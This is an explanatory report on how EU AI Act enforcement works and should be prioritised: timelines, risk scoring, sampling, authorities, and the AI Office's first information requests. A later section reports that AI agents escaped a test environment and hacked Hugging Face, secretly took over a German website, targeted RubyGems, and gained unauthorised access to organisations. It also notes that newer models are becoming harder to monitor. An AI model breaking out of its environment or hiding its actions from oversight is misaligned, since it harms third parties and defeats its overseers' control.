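| February 2025 | The first eight bans, such as the one on emotion recognition at work |
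| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices |

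*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, confirms that the transparency duties kept their original date. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output.

In December 2026, an authority can look for "nudification" apps, emotion recognition in offices and unmarked synthetic images, but it cannot hold a CV-sorting tool to the high-risk requirements. It would also have difficulty using the Act against a dangerous one. Under Article 79, it can order a correction only if the tool breaches the Act, and the relevant requirements do not apply yet. Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define that class do not apply yet either. The Omnibus did not postpone the articles on incident reports and access to training data, but these also depend on the high-risk class. Until December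 2027, the authority would have to rely on its general product powers or on other law, such as data protection.

Many systems will be exempt from the requirements even after that. A provider that lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An authority will therefore need to know when each system first went on sale and what the provider has changed since. The systems that most need attention may be old ones that few of the rules cover.

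### A worked ranking

Suppose all the rules are in force and an authority with staff for two full inspections has to choose among five AI deployments. The figures below are invented. The probability is the chance of a serious fault within a year, and the score is the product of the three inputs, as before.

| Deployment | Probability | Severity | People harmed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-sorting tool used by 40 employers | 10% | 5 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
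| Exam-scoring system | 5% | 5 | 6,000 | 1,500 |
| Triage system in a hospital emergency department | 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Credit-scoring system at a small lender | 10% | 4 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Online shop's chatbot | 50% | 0.01 | 20,000 | 100 |

The authority inspects the CV tool and the exam system. The chatbot is the most likely to go wrong but ranks last, because its mistakes do little harm. The authority could not have made this choice from the legal class alone, because the first four deployments are all likely to be high-risk under the Act.

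If the probability of a serious fault in the triage system is 5% instead of 1%, the system's score rises to 2,500, which puts it first, and the exam system is no longer inspected. The triage system overtakes the exam system at just 3%, so a threefold error is enough to reverse the ranking. An authority with no record of past failures could easily make an error that large. In the earlier comparison of a joinery and a warehouse, only an error of at least a hundredfold could have changed the ranking.

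The authority can reduce this uncertainty before it commits its staff. Asking the provider for the triage system's test results takes much less time than a full inspection and could show whether 1% is plausible. The same request would be pointless for the chatbot, because its score would rise only to 200 even if a fault were certain. Preliminary checks are most useful where the results could change which systems the authority inspects.

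### What a random sample adds

Random checks test whether the authority is right about the systems that it ranks low. If a share p of the systems has a serious fault, the chance that n randomly chosen systems all turn out to be sound is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

When an authority checks n systems and finds no serious fault, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the fault rate at the value that would give this result a 5% chance. For reasonably large samples, that limit is close to 3/n, so the shortcut is called the "rule of three". If an authority checks 60 systems and finds no serious fault, it can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/60, or 5%.

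That is only modest reassurance, because a rate of 5% among 2,000 systems would still mean 100 with serious faults. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean checks. The calculation also assumes that inspectors notice every serious fault. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 10%. And a sample from the EU database excludes systems that providers never registered.

Sixty full inspections would be far too many for the authority in the example, but it might manage sixty remote or documentary checks, especially if several countries shared them. Article 11 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets an authority use evidence from another member state without further formalities. The share of checks chosen at random should stay small, though, because inspectors in Gujarat found fewer extreme polluters on random visits.

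### Where AI differs from a factory

An AI authority starts with no record comparable to OSHA's injury data. Article 11 allows for this, since authorities must consider how often hazards occur only "where available", meaning where they have that information. Incident reports will help eventually, but they will overrepresent harms that are easy to see, such as a death in hospital, and miss many discriminatory rejections. The best substitute is expert scoring, based on the criteria in Article 7 and revised as random checks produce results. Experts may agree much less about AI than about kitchens, so authorities should treat their first scores as provisional.

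AI systems also change after an inspection. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that its provider retrains overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak, while the hospital's engineers make further modifications. The provider insists it is still the same system, and many doctors disagree. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but someone has to decide when a series of small changes amounts to one.

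*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers submit a plan of expected changes, and methods for assessing each one, before a system goes on the market. Regulators would approve the plan in advance, as they do for some medical technology. An inspector could later check whether the provider had kept to it, which is more useful than certifying a version that may be replaced within a month. The paper acknowledges that such plans cannot cover spontaneous changes. An authority could address those by scoring the system again after any large unplanned update.

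Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that occasional oversight does not suit AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They recount how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system, with different users at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Good results at one site may therefore be a poor guide to results at another, and an authority would need to examine records of what agents do in use as well as test results.

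Harm to rights is difficult to score. The Act applies the term "risk" to dignity, fair trial and non-discrimination as well as to injuries, and some legal scholars consider it contradictory to put a number on a fundamental right. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, think regulators can reconcile scoring with fundamental rights if they consider severity first, though they note that the Commission has not published a method for calculating risk.

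An authority could apply this idea by sorting systems into a few severity bands, based on whether the harm is reversible and whether the victims can avoid it. It would use probability and the number of victims only to rank systems within a band, so it would never have to decide how many unfair rejections equal one death. In the worked example, the triage system would come first even at 1%. But a remote chance of a very severe harm would always outrank a common and fairly serious one, so the top band would have to be small.

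Providers also have a reason to make their systems look safe. Article 6 lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if the provider judges that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. The provider can never exempt a system that profiles people. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies adjust their measurements or systems to get a lower risk classification.

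The law suits the method well here because providers must document their reasons for claiming an exemption and register exempted systems in the EU database. The Omnibus simplified the registration duty but kept it. Article 80 lets authorities use the database to choose which exemptions to check, and provides for fines if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules. An authority could draw a random sample of exempted systems and add those whose descriptions look doubtful, such as a hiring tool that supposedly performs only a "preparatory task" but ranks every applicant. To find providers that register nothing, the authority would have to search the market itself or rely on complaints and whistleblowers.

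The last difficulty is that many products may depend on one general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model. A fault in the model can appear in all of them, and scoring each product separately captures only a small part of the harm. If the small lender in the example used the same model as nine similar lenders, a shared fault would score 4,000 instead of 400 and move from fourth place to first. This is Black and Baldwin's objection about small risks that add up. To score a fault across everyone exposed to it, the authority has to record which model each product uses.

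A market surveillance authority also has to judge how far a finding about one product applies to others. Ferrario argues that the Act contains no test of its own for when two stand-alone systems count as the same. Two lenders may use the same model with different data, instructions and safeguards, so a fault in one lender's product is a good reason to check the other's but does not prove that it has the same fault. National authorities cannot always examine the model, because the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with any information it considers relevant.

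## How AI enforcement has worked so far

The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. Four months of practice show which firms and questions it chose first, but it is too early to tell whether enforcement has reduced harm.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise nearly everything else. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, while a national authority supervises a CV-sorting tool that a small firm built on another company's model.

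### National authorities

Member states had to name their authorities, and a single point of contact for each country, by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's list contained eight of the 27 contacts seven months after that deadline. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) found 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway by September 2026. Only Bulgaria and Iceland still lacked a defined structure.

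Some of the improvement reflects different ways of counting. Cabas Arráiz searched national laws and decrees and found authorities that the Commission's portals did not yet list. The March figure therefore probably understated how many countries had chosen authorities, though naming an authority in a decree does not give it staff.

The law firm CMS gives a far larger number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. It counted every product regulator that governments had notified, in 38 categories from toys to lifts, because any of these products may contain AI. The total includes a regional agency in northern Finland, Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. Many of these bodies may rarely deal with AI systems, so the 2,000 is better read as an upper limit, and Cabas Arráiz's 41 as a rough count of the bodies with a specific AI mandate.

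Even 41 authorities will find it hard to produce a common ranking of risks. About two-thirds of the countries on Cabas Arráiz's map, including Ireland, France and Italy, divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for finance, data protection and telecoms. Roughly a quarter, including Spain, the Netherlands and Germany, partly concentrate it in one main body. CMS notes that Germany's draft law left many other authorities in place beside the main one, and that Spain's draft bill gave its new AI agency responsibility for only some of the high-risk uses.

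Dividing the work by sector helps because a financial regulator already knows which lenders exist and holds records on them. But if each regulator ranks only its own sector, regulators can miss a riskier system in one sector while inspecting a less risky one in another. In a hypothetical example, a financial regulator and an employment regulator each have time for two inspections. The riskiest systems in finance score 400 and 300, and those in employment score 2,000, 1,500 and 1,200. The financial regulator inspects the system that scores 300, while nobody inspects the one that scores 1,200. Britain had this "twin peaks" problem with workplace safety. It could be harder to notice with AI, because two regulators with different scoring scales would not know they had the problem.

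Article 81 is the Act's main tool for consistency. If one country acts against a system and another country or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. This can settle a disagreement about a system that an authority has already inspected, but it does not affect which systems authorities inspect. The AI Board, where each member state has one representative, is a more promising place to agree on a shared scale. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members compared their experience of market surveillance and of the banned practices at the Board's meeting on 18 November. A shared scale would at least make the gaps visible, although it would not let one regulator send its inspectors into another's sector.

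### The AI Office's powers and staff

A labour inspectorate has to choose which of hundreds of thousands of workplaces to inspect, but only a few dozen companies matter to the AI Office, and it can write to all of them. It mainly has to choose which issues to raise and how thoroughly to check the companies' answers.

It has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

- Article 91: demand documents and information.
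- Article 92: evaluate a model, with access to it.
- Article 93: require corrective measures, up to withdrawing or recalling the model.
- Article 101: impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The providers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control over the model.

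Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt the second kind of evaluation. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build products on other companies' models, which could bring it information that a provider would rather not volunteer.

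Reports of the AI Office's size vary because they count different units. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a *New York Times* count of about 40 people in the AI safety unit, which seems to be the same team. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

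Seventy-one people for a few dozen companies is a high ratio by the standards of workplace safety, where premises far outnumber inspectors. But a safety inspector can see whether a machine has a guard, whereas the AI Office needs specialists who can design and run tests to check a developer's claim that a model cannot help with a cyberattack. According to Uuk's summary of the *Times* article, the office is still building this expertise.

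### The first requests for information

Before August the Commission relied on companies' goodwill, with uneven results. OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them on 26 August in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission confirmed them at a press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some later accounts give that date for the requests themselves.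 More questions followed in the autumn.

| Request | Recipients | Proactive or reactive |
|---|---|---|
| August: copyright and training data | More than 30 companies | Proactive |
| August: security and safety practices | Some of the most advanced developers | Partly reactive |
| November: recent safety incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic | Reactive |
| November: whether new models are harder to monitor | OpenAI and Anthropic | Proactive |

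For the copyright requests, the Commission picked companies that had not published the required summary or had ignored its informal questions. It was selecting by track record, which the OECD accepts as one factor among several. This takes little effort, since anyone can see that a summary is missing, but it targets likely rule-breaking rather than likely harm.

The safety requests come closer to the risk-based method. The Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside advice on safety, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A failure in any of these areas could have serious consequences. Virkkunen said that not every provider received the questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Questioning the companies it knew least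 about was a sensible use of a small staff. However, a company may avoid formal questions by talking to the Commission informally, and what it says in those talks is no better verified than a written reply.

The reason for the safety requests is less clear. They came weeks after several well-publicised incidents. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, linked requests to two incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed in October match those from August, so Euronews may have been describing the same requests. If so, the incidents had at least some influence on the first round.

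There is no such doubt about the November questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the two companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That hazard could make future incidents harder to detect, so the question is the best example so far of the AI Office looking ahead.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

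Many of these questions stem from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", as 高 reports. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Benifei may have been wrong, or the blog post may have appeared first. Either way, the AI Office learned of the break-in from OpenAI and did not discover it independently.

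Two other cases are more worrying. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website and used it as a message board. The takeover stayed secret for weeks. On 7 September a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had sent an incident report but did not say when, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Euractiv wrote later that month that OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesman's direct statement deserves more weight, but since he gave no date, the report may have arrived only after the story was about to come out.

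The other case involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that it had received no formal incident report.

OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that the threshold for "serious" is unclear. It is also disputed how far the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. According to the *New York Times* article that Uuk summarises, the Act generally exempts testing before release, which made it unclear whether the Hugging Face case was covered. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*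 (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The gap also exists outside Europe. GovAI reports that Californian officials decided the break-in fell below their state's reporting threshold.

The number of reports a company files is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. A company with few reports may be safe, or it may define "serious" narrowly. If the AI Office lowered a company's rating for each incident it reported, companies would have a reason not to report incidents.

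GovAI proposes that companies report near misses, including those during training and internal testing, and that independent investigators examine the most serious cases, which EU rules do not currently require. It also proposes that governments try "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Reports of near misses would be especially useful to the AI Office because, like Northern Rock's supervisors, it oversees too few companies to learn much from disasters alone. But safe harbour would need limits so that a company could not report a serious hazard and then leave it in place.

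### The dispute over pace

By early December, the formal steps the Commission had made public were all requests for information. Critics consider this too little. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. In November, three advocacy groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about themselves, such as computing power and test results.

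The request for verification is the stronger half of the letter. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Two companies could both report that a model passed, after tests of very different difficulty. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. Lena thinks that access is necessary but not enough, and suggests that every developer disclose these choices under a public list of categories. That would help the AI Office compare companies, but the office would still have to check whether the disclosures were true.

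There is also a reasonable case for beginning with questions. Responsive regulation recommends this for firms that are new to a set of rules, and the AI Office needs evidence before it can defend a fine in court, especially where lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative" and sees the August requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to be ready. The requests also have legal force. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission's spokesman told developers to get their house in order and mentioned that the Commission could restrict or recall models.

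This case supports delaying penalties much more strongly than delaying checks, because an evaluation is not a punishment and may confirm that a developer's safeguards work. Waiting for a second or third round of written answers is reasonable when a copyright summary is missing, but much less so when a company's models have already broken into somebody else's systems. The OECD's leniency towards newcomers does not extend to dangers of that kind.

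The AI Office has another reason not to wait long before evaluating a model. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Until it evaluates the model, it has to rely on the developer's account of what went wrong and whether the repair has worked.
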